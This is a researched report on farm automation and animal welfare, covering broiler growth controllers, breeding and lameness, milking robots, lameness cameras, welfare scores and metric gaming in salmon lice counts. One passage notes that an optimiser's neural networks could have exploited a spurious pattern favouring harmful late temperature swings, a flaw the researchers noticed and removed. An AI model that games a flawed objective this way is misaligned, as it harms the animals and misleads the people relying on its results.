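Demmers and colleagues gave their controller four growth curves to follow. They tested each curve in one room of about 265 Ross 308 chickens, a widely used fast-growing breed.

| Reference curve from day 12 | Target at 50 days | Actual weight | Average error | Feed conversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.85 kg | 2.73 kg | 1.8% | 1.91 |
| 12% above standard | 3.20 kg | 3.10 kg | 1.8% | 1.84 |
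| 12% below standard | 2.51 kg | 2.44 kg | 2.8% | 2.02 |
| 12% below until day 30, then 12% above | 2.85 kg | 2.72 kg | 1.6% | 1.93 |

A blocked feeder caused most of the extra error on the slow curve. The birds fell as much as 16% below their target, and the controller brought them back within four days by feeding them more. The method worked much less well on pigs, with average errors of 10.5% and 10.9%. The researchers had less data for the pig model. Larger swings in the pigs' rations might have improved it, but the researchers avoided them to prevent harm to the animals.

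The fast curve had the lowest feed conversion ratio, and Demmers and colleagues call it the best of the four economically. A manager who picks the curve by feed cost would therefore pick the fast one. With only one room per curve, the differences in the ratio could be partly due to chance. The feed also had about 15% less protein and energy than the industry standard, which left the birds room to catch up after a slow start. A flock on full-strength feed might not catch up.

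Tracking error was the same on the standard and fast curves, so a low error is no evidence that the birds are healthy. Demmers and colleagues suggest that a slow start could benefit the birds' legs, but they report no lameness measurements. A direct test would use one controller to raise one breed on a slow and a fast curve, and several breeds on a single curve. All the groups would be equally lame if automation itself caused the harm, but if growth caused it, the slow group would walk better and breeds that grew at the same rate would walk about equally well.

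### Predictive control of temperature

On commercial farms, broilers usually eat as much as they like. Johansen argues in a doctoral thesis that research on feed control therefore doesn't fit industrial practice, and that temperature and light are more practical controls.

Johansen and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Danish barn equipment company SKOV, tested their software in a commercial house with about 40,000 birds. Its objective function was the feed conversion ratio at slaughter, which it tried to lower with each flock, without a growth curve to follow. It fitted neural networks to the records of earlier flocks, predicted how a different temperature schedule would change the ratio, and set the schedule for the next flock. If a flock did worse, the software went back to the best recent schedule and tried another change.

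The researchers first worked out the best strategy in a simple simulation. For a 34-day flock, the lowest ratio came from slowing the birds' growth for the first nine and a half days and then growing them as fast as possible. In the simulation, the only way to slow growth was to keep the house too hot or too cold.

Something similar happened in the real house in the summer of 2018. The new schedule was about half a degree cooler than the previous one on days 0–4 and 9–15, and the operator saw mild signs of cold stress in the young birds. They finished 200 g heavier than the previous flock on only 100 g more feed. The feed conversion ratio fell by 1.4%, or by about 6% after the researchers adjusted both flocks to the same weight. This was a single flock, and the researchers warn that short tests on animals can mislead. If the gain was real, the system worked as intended and the cold stress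 was a side effect.

The software allowed a new temperature schedule to differ from the best recent one by at most 0.5°C on the first day, rising to 2°C by day 35. This limited each step but not the total change, because the allowed range shifted whenever a new schedule became the best. Over many flocks, the house could get much colder for young chicks without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum temperature would prevent that.

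The neural networks also had a flaw that the optimiser could have exploited. Ripples in the training data made it look as if rapid temperature swings late in the flock would improve the ratio. Real swings would stress the birds and reduce their appetite. The researchers noticed the pattern and smoothed it out by changing the objective to cover the last few measurements instead of only the final one.

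Weighing was also a problem because heavy broilers step onto automatic scales less often than light ones, so the scales tend to read low from about day 15. In the records from this house, the final reading was 27 g too low on average, with a standard deviation of 116 g. Johansen and colleagues corrected for this by relying more on the accurate weights from the slaughterhouse. Without such a correction, a feed controller would give extra feed to a flock already on target. Even an accurate average can hide struggling birds, and Dawkins points out in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* that poultry houses set feed, light and drinker height for the average needs of the flock.

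### How breeding changed the birds

Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains of chicken to 56 days on the same modern diet. A strain unselected since 1957 reached 905 g, a 1978 strain reached 1,808 g, and a 2005 Ross 308 strain reached 4,202 g. Because the birds had the same feed and housing, the difference is almost entirely genetic. No controller setting could make the 1957 birds follow a modern growth curve.

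Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, list side effects of selecting broilers for growth, including obesity, susceptibility to disease and poor hatching. They say the industry responded with measures including special lighting, antibiotics and new ways of heating and cooling incubators. Better management can therefore hide a genetic decline, much as good staff kept mortality down in Danish herds with large litters.

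### Lameness

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest British survey of lameness in broilers. Vets visited 176 flocks from five companies that produced more than half of the UK's broilers. They scored the walking of about 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of birds scored 3 or worse, a level at which studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Farms had culled some of the lamest birds before the visits.

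Flocks varied widely. At one company, 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse on the first visit, compared with 23–30% at the other four. Knowles and colleagues estimated how breed and several farm practices related to a flock's average score. Switching a whole flock from the worse of the two main commercial breeds to the better one was associated with an improvement of 0.24 points. The table shows how much each practice would have to change to match that improvement, according to their model.

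| Change in management | Size of change | Range in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier slaughter | 5 days | 28–56 days |
| More darkness | 3 hours a day | 0–8.5 hours |
| More whole wheat in the feed | 14 percentage points | 0–30% |
| Fewer birds in the house | 18.5 kg per square metre | 15.9–44.8 kg |

These are associations, so changing one practice might not have exactly this effect. Most of the practices probably affect walking through growth, because birds stop eating in the dark and digest whole wheat slowly. Flocks with dusty or broken feed pellets also walked better, presumably because they ate less. A manager who fixed the pellets to improve growth might well make the birds lamer.

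Nearly all the birds in the survey came from two mainstream types, so it provides little evidence about slower-growing breeds. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reviews experiments that compare a wider range. In one, 27–39% of birds from three breeds gaining 63 g a day were obviously lame, against 10% from a breed gaining 46 g a day in similar housing. That difference suggests that genetics affects lameness. Growth rate also matters within a breed. When researchers restricted the feed of Cobb 700 chickens so that they gained 48 g a day instead of 66 g, the birds walked better.

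Another experiment tested 16 breeds on how long they could stay standing and how often they crossed an obstacle. Slower-growing breeds generally did better, but breeds with similar growth rates did not differ significantly. However, in a separate study, four commercial crosses with almost identical growth rates differed in walking ability, so growth rate explains a lot of the genetic difference but probably not all of it.

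However, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study published in August 2026, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. It examined birds that had died or that farmers had killed on the farm. If fewer birds die in slower-growing flocks, leg disorders can account for the same share of deaths while affecting fewer birds. The result is a reason to be cautious about conclusions on deaths from leg problems, but it doesn't refute the experiments on walking.

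### Hearts and breast muscle

Selective breeding has enlarged broilers' muscles more than the organs that supply them with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* links this mismatch to ascites, a condition in which heart failure makes fluid collect in the belly. In a comparison of two strains, the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites. Thin mountain air worsens the oxygen shortage, so the same birds face a higher risk on farms at high altitude.

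The review *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* explains that in susceptible birds, the blood vessels of the lungs cannot carry the extra blood flow, so pressure rises and overloads the right side of the heart. It adds that fast growth does not inevitably cause heart failure. Genes create the risk, and air quality and temperature can make the strain worse.

Breast muscle diseases include wooden breast, in which the muscle hardens, and white striping, in which pale lines of fat and scar tissue run through it. At five weeks of age, breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern Ross 708 broiler's body, compared with about 9% in a line unselected since the 1950s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. The muscle grows after hatching mainly because its fibres get thicker, and the supply of small blood vessels doesn't always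 keep up. The increase in breast size is clearly genetic, so a genetic contribution to these diseases is plausible, but this doesn't show how much disease a slower growth curve would prevent.

### The hunger of parent birds

Broilers' parents carry the same genes for growth and appetite, but they have to live long enough to breed. They would grow too heavy if they ate freely, so farms restrict their feed. While growing up, they get as little as 20–25% of what they would eat by choice, according to the EFSA opinion *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*.

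*Effect of early photostimulation at 15-weeks of age and everyday spin feeding* gives a target weight of about 2.1 kg for young hens at 20 to 22 weeks. Their offspring reach that weight in about five weeks. The recommended growth curve for parent birds has stayed the same while broilers' growth potential has risen, so the gap between how much the hens are fed and how much they want to eat has widened. Some farms dilute the feed with fibre or other fillers so that the birds can eat more of it, but research has linked both restricting and diluting feed to poor welfare.

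A controller could keep these breeding hens exactly on their target growth curve, and they would still be hungry. A slower curve can also do only so much for the broilers themselves, because withholding feed from a fast-growing breed may protect the birds' legs but leave them hungry. A breed that grows slowly while eating freely avoids this trade-off. Feed restriction directly causes the parents' hunger, but farms restrict feed because of the genetics that make the offspring grow fast. The EU's 2007 directive on meat chickens does not apply to farms that keep only breeding birds.

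### EFSA's limit on growth and the producers' reply

EFSA's opinion *Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) recommends a maximum growth rate of 50 g a day. At that rate, a chick would take about 40 days to reach 2,050 g, instead of 34. The opinion identifies selection for fast growth as one of the main hazards to broilers and advises farms to use slower-growing or more robust breeds. It also recommends ending feed restriction for parent birds and keeping at most 11 kg of birds per square metre.

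Farming groups attacked the opinion on the day it came out. In their joint statement, *EFSA Scientific Opinion on broilers on farms* (2023), they said the recommendations would lead to the loss of most of Europe's poultry sector and called the density limit the "most shocking" proposal. FeedNavigator's *EU farming organizations aghast at EFSA broiler and hen welfare recommendations* (2023) quotes their estimate that a barn would hold 72% fewer birds and their complaint that farmers would have to make large investments.

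The 72% figure is correct for a barn stocked at about 39 kg per square metre. A company that wanted to keep as many birds as before would need roughly three and a half times the floor space. For a barn at 31 kg, the average in the British survey, the cut would be 65%, still drastic. But the cut comes from the density limit. A farm could switch to a slower-growing breed without thinning out its barns so much, so the groups' strongest figure is not an argument against switching breeds.

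Slower-growing birds need more feed because they live longer and use energy just to stay alive. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kg needs 27% more feed energy than a current fast-growing one. More feed generally means more cropland and more emissions, so the environmental objection to slower growth is serious. However, that bird gains only about 39 g a day, so a bird growing at EFSA's limit of 50 g a day should need considerably less extra feed. Further selection for speed would bring fairly little environmental benefit. The same paper finds that breeding broilers up to their apparent biological limit would bring slaughter forward by only 1.2 days and save 8% of feed energy.

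A limit on growth would also need careful wording. If it applied to average gain, a farm could comply by raising a fast-growing breed and restricting its feed to keep growth under 50 g a day, but the birds might be as hungry as their parents. A limit on how fast the breed grows when it eats freely would be harder to get around in this way. Breeding companies already sell suitable birds. Aviagen, which supplies the Ross 308, also sells slower-growing Ranger breeds, and Riber and Wurtz list others from Hubbard and Cobb.

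Organic farms in Denmark already work under a growth limit, and a small change in that limit may have affected how well their birds walk. In a survey from 2016 and 2017, 9.8% of organic broilers had gait scores of 2 or worse, compared with 36.2% of conventional ones. The permitted growth rate later rose from 35 to 38 g a day, and farms changed to a different breed. When researchers surveyed organic flocks again in 2022, birds with a perfect gait were an eighth as common as before. The researchers suspect that the new breed and the higher limit were responsible, but gait had also worsened in conventional flocks, so something else may have contributed, such as a difference in scoring between the two surveys.

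## Milking robots, health sensors and automatic welfare scores

A milking robot handles cows one at a time, whereas a broiler controller works with the average weight of a whole flock. A few settings in the farm's software determine how the robot handles each cow.

### How a robot admits, feeds and flags a cow

Each cow wears an electronic tag, which the robot reads when she steps into the box. The software checks how long ago she was last milked. If less than the minimum milking interval has passed, the robot lets her out unmilked, which farmers call a refusal. Otherwise it scans her udder, attaches the cups and pours out concentrate, the energy-rich feed that tempts cows to come.

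Lessire, Hornick and Dufrasne (2022), in *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows*, describe a Belgian research farm where a cow's daily feed allowance rose from 1 kg to either 2 kg or 4 kg over the first 70 days after calving, depending on her group. After that, it depended only on her milk yield. Indoor herds can get more. In the herd studied in *Monitoring cow comfort and rumen health indices in a cubicle-housed herd* (2015), the median cow ate 6.1 kg a day at the robot, and the highest intake was 13 kg.

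Lessire and colleagues compared minimum intervals between milkings of four and six hours in 39 grazing cows for 53 days. Cows gave almost exactly the same amount of milk with either interval, so a manager who looked only at milk would have had no reason to prefer one. With the shorter interval, however, each cow was milked 2.26 times a day instead of 2.13, and the robot refused her 0.93 times a day instead of 1.23, which saved her a wasted trip about every third day.

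The software raises an alert when a figure crosses a threshold. If a cow has not come for milking within a set number of hours, a worker herds her into a fetch pen, which she can leave only through the robot. Other alerts depend on sensors in the milk line, on a collar or inside the cow's stomach. The software compares their readings with those expected of a healthy cow.

### Milk per robot per day

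A robot costs the same whether it milks 40 cows or 60, so owners want to keep it busy. The usual indicator is:

milk per robot per day = cows × milkings per cow × milk per milking

*Milking time behavior of dairy cows in a free-flow automated milking system* (Solano, Halbach and colleagues, 2022) describes a Wisconsin farm that had one robot for a pen of 59 cows. At the herd's daily average of 2.7 milkings and 40 kg of milk per cow, the robot did about 160 milkings a day, one every nine minutes, and collected about 2,360 kg. Solano and colleagues say that manufacturers have focused on milking speed and the time cows spend in the milking box so that each robot can serve more cows.

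Robot software also reports the time between visits, the number of refusals and the feed each cow receives, and some systems record how long the robot takes to find the teats and attach the cups. These figures make slow cows easy to identify. If two cows each give 36 kg a day in three milkings, but one takes six minutes per milking and the other ten, they score the same on milk per cow. But on a fully occupied robot, replacing the slow cow with a fast one frees 12 minutes a day, enough for two more six-minute milkings. A manager judged on milk per robot therefore has a reason to cull a healthy, productive cow.

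Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022) warn in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* that animals may go hungry or be removed from the herd if they don't quickly learn to use automatic milking or feeding systems. They don't estimate how often this happens.

### Waiting, lying down and forced routes

Cows are most active around dawn and dusk, so a milking robot with enough capacity on average can still have a queue at those times.

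Solano and colleagues filmed the pen for five days and analysed the behaviour of 40 of the 59 cows on two of those days. The average cow waited 88 minutes a day to get into the robot, but individual waits ranged from 5 minutes to more than 5 hours. First-calf cows in early lactation waited about 2 hours. Some dominant cows pushed past the end of a gate to get in ahead of cows in the fetch pen, and others left the robot and shoved aside the cows at the front of the queue.

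Cows that waited at least two hours a day lay down for 9.5 hours, compared with 11.1 hours for the rest. The recommended herd average is 11.5 to 12.5 hours, because cows that stand too long are more likely to go lame. The researchers left lame cows out of the sample, so lameness doesn't explain the difference. But first-calf cows waited longer and lay down less, so inexperience or low rank may explain part of the difference. The study also covered only one pen on one farm.

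Most milking robot reports omit waiting time because of the equipment chosen for the barn. Where cows move freely, no gate registers when a cow joins the queue, so the farmer's screen shows her milkings and refusals but not how long she waited. On farms with selection gates, software can measure the wait. In *Time budgets of dairy cows in a cow-calf contact system* (2023), gate records showed that cows kept with their calves waited 2.4 hours a day and the others 1.2 hours.

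Some barns use forced traffic, in which cows must pass through the robot to get from the beds to the feed. The review *Unlocking insights* (2024) says this may increase visits but alters the cows' behaviour. Under free traffic, staff often have to fetch cows that won't come. Forced traffic increases visits partly by removing the cows' choice, so the visit count becomes a weaker measure of their willingness to be milked.

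Solano and colleagues suggest cheaper remedies, including three that require no software changes: a barrier to protect the cow at the front of the queue, an exit that leads away from the entrance, and training for heifers before they join the herd.

### Benefits and udder health

Robots also compare well with the parlours they replace. On many farms with parlours, staff take the whole group to be milked two or three times a day. Gaworski (2023), in *Behavior of Cows in the Lying Area*, studied how many cows have to get up from their beds when the gates open. Solano and colleagues report that parlour-milked cows spend an average of 2.7 hours a day away from the pen, including walking and milking. The average wait for a robot is shorter, at 1.5 hours, but doesn't include milking.

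The time saved has not clearly led to more rest. Average lying times are 10.6 to 11.5 hours a day in robot herds and 10.5 to 12 hours in parlour herds. Lameness affects 17–30% of cows in robot herds and 21–25% in parlour herds. These ranges come from separate studies of different farms, so they can't show what would happen if a farm switched, but there is no sign in them of a large improvement or harm.

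The benefits to farmers are better established. Tuyttens and colleagues cite several studies in which robots reduced labour, made working hours more flexible and improved farmers' quality of life. According to Lessire and colleagues, robots milk cows kept indoors 2.6 to 2.7 times a day, compared with about twice in conventional systems, and more frequent milking usually raises yield.

Tuyttens and colleagues cite research that associates milking robots with more spread of udder infections between cows and higher somatic cell counts in the bulk tank. A rise in cell count that stays below the legal limit would have no regulatory consequence, and milk per robot would barely change unless infected cows gave noticeably less.

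Some problems have no obvious indicator. Farmers in the Netherlands reported herds that crowded together and avoided part of the barn, so the cows stood more and ate and drank less. A study that compared these farms with others found that robots, recently built barns and earlier checks for stray voltage were more common on the affected farms. The checks may well have been a response to the problem, and the study doesn't show that robots caused it.

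### Which sensors farmers buy

Tuyttens and colleagues argue that farm sensors measure what is easy or profitable to measure, which may not be what matters most to the animal. They cite a 2019 survey of Italian farms:

| Automated system | Share of farms |
|---|---|
| Detecting when cows are in heat | 48.6% |
| Recording milk yield | 39.4% |
| Milking robots | 3.4% |
| Monitoring how cows walk | 0.2% |

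Farmers lose money when a missed heat delays the next calf, and sensors detect heat at least as well as people do. Lameness also costs money, but farmers tend to underestimate it. *Grazing Cow Behavior's Association with Mild and Moderate Lameness* (2020) reports that their estimates are usually a third or even a quarter of the true figure. Tuyttens and colleagues write that most farmers think their animals' welfare is already adequate, and that some may fear inspection if a sensor records problems.

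The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In October 2024, *Evaluation of ‘In-Parlour Scoring’ (IPS) to Detect Lameness in Dairy Cows* still described automated lameness detection as less widely available than heat sensors.

Few products have had a proper external validation, meaning a test on animals and farms that were not used to develop them. Tuyttens and colleagues cite research that found such tests for only 14% of the systems sold for assessing dairy cow welfare. Baxter and colleagues cited a figure of 5% for pig sensors. In *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (August 2026), Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of lameness detection with reported accuracies of 70–98%. They concluded that camera systems did well in controlled settings but were sensitive to changing conditions, and called for tests across many farms.

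A system that is accurate in one setting can be nearly useless in another. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects* (2023) describes a commercial ear-tag system used on 60 beef heifers. The system issued 146 health alerts for 34 of the heifers, only 3 of which needed treatment. Staff found foot rot in 9 more heifers that had received no alert, so the system missed three-quarters of the sick animals.

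*Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* followed up 102 mastitis alerts on dairy farms. Because nobody examined the cows without alerts every day, the study could estimate how often an alert was right but not how many cases the system missed. Farmers also notice false alarms much more readily than missed cases.

### How accurate lameness cameras are

The best-studied lameness camera is CattleEye, made by a Belfast company. It uses an ordinary security camera hung above the passage where cows leave the parlour. According to Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection*, the software needs about two seconds of video. It recognises the cow by her coat and head shape, follows points on her body from frame to frame, and passes their movements to a neural network, which gives her a score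 from 0 to 100. Cows that score 50 or more count as lame.

On three farms, the camera's assessment of whether a cow was lame matched an experienced vet's in 87% of 6,040 comparisons. The vet judged 12% of the cows lame, so a camera that classified every cow as not lame would have matched the vet 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement.

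A stricter test is whether the camera flags cows whose feet prove to be damaged when a trimmer lifts them. Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system*, repeated this test on a larger scale, on 11 British farms. Sensitivity is the share of affected cows that the assessor flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected cows that it does not flag.

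| Study and assessor | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, painful lesions: camera | 52% | 81% |
| 2023, painful lesions: vet | 29% | 89% |
| 2025, severe lesions: camera | 53% | 74% |
| 2025, severe lesions: vets | 60% | 78% |

In the earlier study, which examined the feet of only 84 cows, the camera appeared to do much better than a vet. In the larger study, the vets did slightly better than the camera on both measures. Siachos and colleagues reasonably describe the two as comparable, but each missed at least four in ten cows with severe lesions.

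If 100 cows in a herd of 1,000 had severe lesions, the camera, at the 2025 accuracy, would flag 53 of them and 234 other cows, so fewer than one in five flagged cows would have a severe lesion. Some of the other flagged cows would have milder damage worth treating. A farm can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the camera would then miss more lame cows.

The camera's advantage is that it scores every cow after every milking. Siachos and colleagues found that the scores of cows with severe lesions were already higher 23 days before trimming. When they used a month of scores instead of one weekly average, and chose the best thresholds, the camera was more sensitive than the vets.

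Human judgement also limits the camera's accuracy. UBC Dairy Centre's *Reimagining Lameness Assessments on Farm with Elo-rankings, crowd workers, and AI* (2025) notes that trained assessors often disagree, and one person may score the same video differently on different days. A network trained on inconsistent scores learns their errors. CattleEye's method is closed, as *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* (2025) points out, so outsiders can't easily check how much inconsistent scoring affects it.

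### From an alert to a treated foot

An alert helps a cow only if someone looks at her feet. At Highfields Farm in Cheshire, which milks 1,000 cows, the software produces a report the next day, and staff use it to draw up lists for the foot trimmer. The farm can set different thresholds for young and old cows, according to Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm*. Farmers do not always treat lame cows promptly. In the survey *Lameness prevalence and management practices on Irish pasture-based dairy farms* (2022), 49% of farmers aimed to treat a lame cow within 24 hours of noticing her, but 28% waited more than 48 hours.

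Several farms have reported less lameness after installing cameras. At Erw Fawr, a Welsh farm with 300 cows, the share of lame cows fell from 25.4% to 13.5% in six months, and severe cases fell from 5.9% to 1% (Business Wales, 2021). The same person did the scoring throughout, which makes the drop more credible. However, the farmer also increased the foot trimmer's visits from one to two a month, and there was no comparison group. The trial began in April, so the season may have helped too.

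Other farms have changed several things at once. Business Wales' *Moreton Farm Project Update* (2025) describes a camera introduced alongside more frequent trimming, first-aid training for staff and painkillers for newly lame cows. Combining these measures is sensible for the farm, but it leaves unclear how much the camera contributed to any improvement.

A University of Liverpool trial on one large farm had a comparison group. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports that severe lameness was four times less common in cows monitored by the camera, and moderate and chronic cases were 2.5 times less common. That would be a very large benefit, but the result needs repeating on other farms.

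A smaller American experiment found a much smaller effect. Cramer, Shepley and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of early intervention protocols*, selected cows in a 2,300-cow herd whose camera scores were rising. They sent 64 with odd numbers to the trimmer and left 68 with even numbers off the trimmer's list. Over the next 56 days, 11% of the trimmed cows' scores exceeded their previous maximum, compared with 13% for the others. The researchers, some of whom worked for CattleEye, emphasise larger effects in first-calf cows and cows with low initial scores, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

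The American trial tested trimming hooves when a cow's score rose, whereas the Liverpool result reflects every change that monitoring led to on the farm, so both could be right. Together they suggest cameras can help farms that act on the scores, but they don't yet support a reliable estimate of how much they help.

Farms can also lower their lameness rate by culling lame cows, even if just as many cows go lame as before. Lameness at Highfields fell to the low teens after the camera arrived, but Farmers Weekly cautions that it was too early to claim a lasting reduction, partly because cows with persistently poor scores were leaving the herd. Culling may spare a chronically lame cow further pain, but a buyer who rewards a low rate should also ask for the number of new cases and the number of cows culled.

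Breeders may soon use the scores too. GEA (2025), which distributes CattleEye, announced that the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding and the University of Minnesota had used its data to show that lameness is partly heritable. A trait based on millions of daily scores could fill Net Merit's gap on lameness. But selection would act on the camera's score, so it might also favour cows that walk normally despite sore feet.

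### Welfare scores for cows and hens

In August 2026 the British retailer Marks and Spencer announced AI monitoring on all 46 farms that supply its milk. DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026) describes software that tracks how each cow walks, how fat she is, how long she spends lying down and eating, and how she behaves with other cows. The software combines her behaviour and mobility into a "cow comfort score". Vets still visit and use the score to support their assessments.

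M&S says farmers in the trials used the data to alter bedding, redesign some stalls and change feeding times so that cows spent less time standing. These changes are useful, and some benefit healthy cows. The company also says the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor. For lameness, this claim is consistent with the Liverpool studies, in which trained assessors missed many bad feet. The announcement includes no figures for lameness before or after the trials. FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026) adds that the retailer has not said how many cows the system will cover or whether farmers will have to pay for it.

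Sainsbury's, a rival supermarket, has cameras on 30 farms. According to Retail Times, the cameras are distinctive because they can show when a cow is thriving, and one possible benefit is more milk from the same feed.

The egg company Noble Foods is testing microphones to monitor laying hens. According to FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026), the two-year project covers a free-range farm in East Yorkshire and one of the company's barns. Software searches the birds' calls and activity for patterns that might give early warning of illness, changed behaviour or poor conditions in the house. The project has not yet shown that the system works on ordinary farms.

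The team has nicknamed it the "Happy-o-Meter", which overstates what an early-warning system can do. If the software is trained on flocks that later fell ill or laid fewer eggs, it will learn to recognise the sounds of disease and lost production. To recognise a contented hen, it would need recordings of hens known from other evidence to be contented, for example because they had been given things that hens will work to get.

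### When the score becomes the proxy

The comfort score shows how hard it is to infer welfare from behaviour. Cows stuck in a robot queue lie down less, but lame cows lie down more, as in the earlier leg sensor example. Hudson and colleagues cite a study in which lame cows lay down for an average of 13.0 hours a day and sound cows for 10.9. In another study, cows that lay down for more than 14.5 hours a day had about 16 times the odds of being severely lame. M&S also includes mobility in its score, which should help, but how much depends on the weights, which the company's announcement doesn't give.

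Tuyttens and colleagues point out that an algorithm may treat the average state as good and flag only departures from it. This works for an illness that affects a few animals at a time but fails when most of the herd has the problem. In the 2024 Austrian study of eleven farms, observers classed 59.7% of cows as at least mildly lame. An alarm that compared each cow with the herd average would treat a mild limp as normal. Comparing each cow with her own past would not help if she was already lame when the system was installed.

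Health can also become a proxy for welfare as a whole. In *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World*, Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues (2020) warn that sensors have mainly measured health and productivity, and that people could come to define welfare by these because farms have data on them. That definition would leave out animals' mental states and their chance to behave naturally. Tuyttens and colleagues add that a definition based on health favours intensive housing, where people can control conditions and treat animals quickly, over systems that give animals more freedom.

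The M&S cameras film cows only indoors. If the comfort score works as the company describes, the benefits of a day at pasture can affect it only through how a cow behaves after she comes in. The score would then give farmers no direct credit for grazing, even if nobody decided that grazing is worthless.

Feelings are the hardest part of welfare to measure. Ordinary inspections already concentrate on injuries and abnormal behaviour, and Tuyttens and colleagues expect software to make this bias worse, because farmers are more likely to buy sensors that detect problems than sensors that detect pleasure. Physiological signs don't reliably distinguish good feelings from bad ones either. Cows' eye temperature, for example, fell during both foot trimming and a tasty meal.

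### Whether monitoring entrenches intensive farming

In response to disagreement over how to define animal welfare, Dawkins proposes in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Researchers can test what animals want by giving them choices, and software could learn to recognise the resulting behaviour. Dawkins thinks smart farming could improve welfare if designers make welfare a priority in the systems' decisions, but that results from commercial farms will be needed to show whether it does.

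Her definition is harder to meet than it looks. A milking robot records thousands of apparently free choices, but a cow that walks in for concentrate has shown only that she wants the feed. Under forced traffic, she may only want to reach the other side of the barn. Choices also depend on the options available. A cow that has never had access to pasture cannot show a preference for it on camera.

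The philosopher Ian Werkheiser has raised a different concern, about what happens to farmers' duties to their animals when software does much of the watching. Ruth Harrison, an early critic of factory farming quoted by Buller and colleagues, raised a version of this worry in the 1960s, when she wrote that mechanical cleaning reduced the time a stockman spent with his animals. Tuyttens and colleagues list similar risks today, including lost skills and too much trust in the equipment. They cite Danish research that identified technical breakdowns as a risk factor for neglect.

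Buller and colleagues, though, think human observation is no longer enough. European rules generally require someone to inspect animals about once a day, and lameness has remained common under these rules. Sensors can monitor animals at night, in large groups and without disturbing them. Where each worker looks after hundreds of cows, a camera may replace very little personal attention.

Critics reply that better monitoring makes such farms easier to run and to defend. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports their concern that technology for detecting pain may do more to strengthen factory farming than to improve it. Tuyttens and colleagues include further industrialisation and higher consumption of animal products among their twelve threats, but note that the evidence for the threats varies greatly.

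Milking robots provide some of the more concrete evidence for the critics. Tuyttens and colleagues say that robots promote housing without grazing, and Lessire and colleagues report that milking frequency falls to around two a day per cow when cows graze. For 60 cows, that would mean about 120 milkings a day instead of roughly 160. An owner who judges the robot by its daily output has a reason to keep the herd indoors, even if the cows would choose to go out. But grass is cheap feed and the Belgian herd grazed successfully with a robot, so that reason is not decisive.

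Monitoring could also put intensive farms at a disadvantage if outsiders could see the results. A retailer with daily lameness figures from every supplier could compare housing systems and pay more for milk from those where fewer cows go lame. Farms would have to share their data for this to happen, and Tuyttens and colleagues suggest that fear of such scrutiny is one reason farmers hesitate to buy welfare sensors.

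## Salmon lice counts and antibiotic totals as targets

A dairy can lower its lameness rate by selling lame cows rather than treating them. Metric gaming, or something close to it, also occurs in salmon farming, antibiotic statistics and the milk records of prize cows. The people responding to these targets are the farm staff who count the lice, the vets and farmers who choose the drugs, and the owners who decide how to look after their best animals.

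Demmers et al. and Johansen et al. let software control broiler houses, but neither team reports the software finding such a loophole by itself. The closest case is the flaw in Johansen's neural networks that made late temperature swings look profitable, which the researchers noticed and removed. Their trials were short and closely supervised, so they are weak evidence about what an optimiser might find on an ordinary farm.

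### Norway's limit on lice

Salmon lice are small crustaceans that feed on a salmon's skin, mucus and blood. Their larvae drift for many kilometres, so lice from farms also infect young wild salmon as they migrate to sea in spring. Norway limits adult female lice, which produce the eggs. Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Forskrift om endring i forskrift om bekjempelse av lakselus* (2017), a regulation from the fisheries ministry, requires farms in southern and central Norway to average fewer than 0.2 adult females per fish in weeks 16 to 21, and fewer than 0.5 in the rest of the year. The strict period comes five weeks later in the north.

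Staff count lice every week on at least 10 to 20 fish per pen and average the results across the whole farm, according to the Norwegian Veterinary Institute's *Telling av lakselus, hvordan forstå og håntere usikkerheten i telleresultatene* (2018). A pen can hold up to 200,000 salmon. On a farm with six pens and 20 sampled fish in each, the count covers 120 fish. The farm complies with the spring limit if staff find 23 adult female lice, an average of 0.19 per fish, but has to act if they find 24, an average of 0.2.

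Chance therefore often decides whether a farm's count falls below the 0.2 limit. If lice are scattered at random and the farm's true average is 0.18, about a third of its counts will still come out at 0.2 or more. If the true average is 0.22, about three counts in ten will come out below the limit. Real lice cluster on some fish, which makes the errors larger.

*Håndtering av falske lusetellinger* (2016) proposed that farms whose permits required an average below 0.20 be allowed to record between 0.20 and 0.30 twice in a row without penalty. In the example, acting only after three high counts in a row would reduce false alarms from 33% to about 4%. But the farm at 0.22 would produce three high counts in a row only about a third of the time, so real breaches would last longer.

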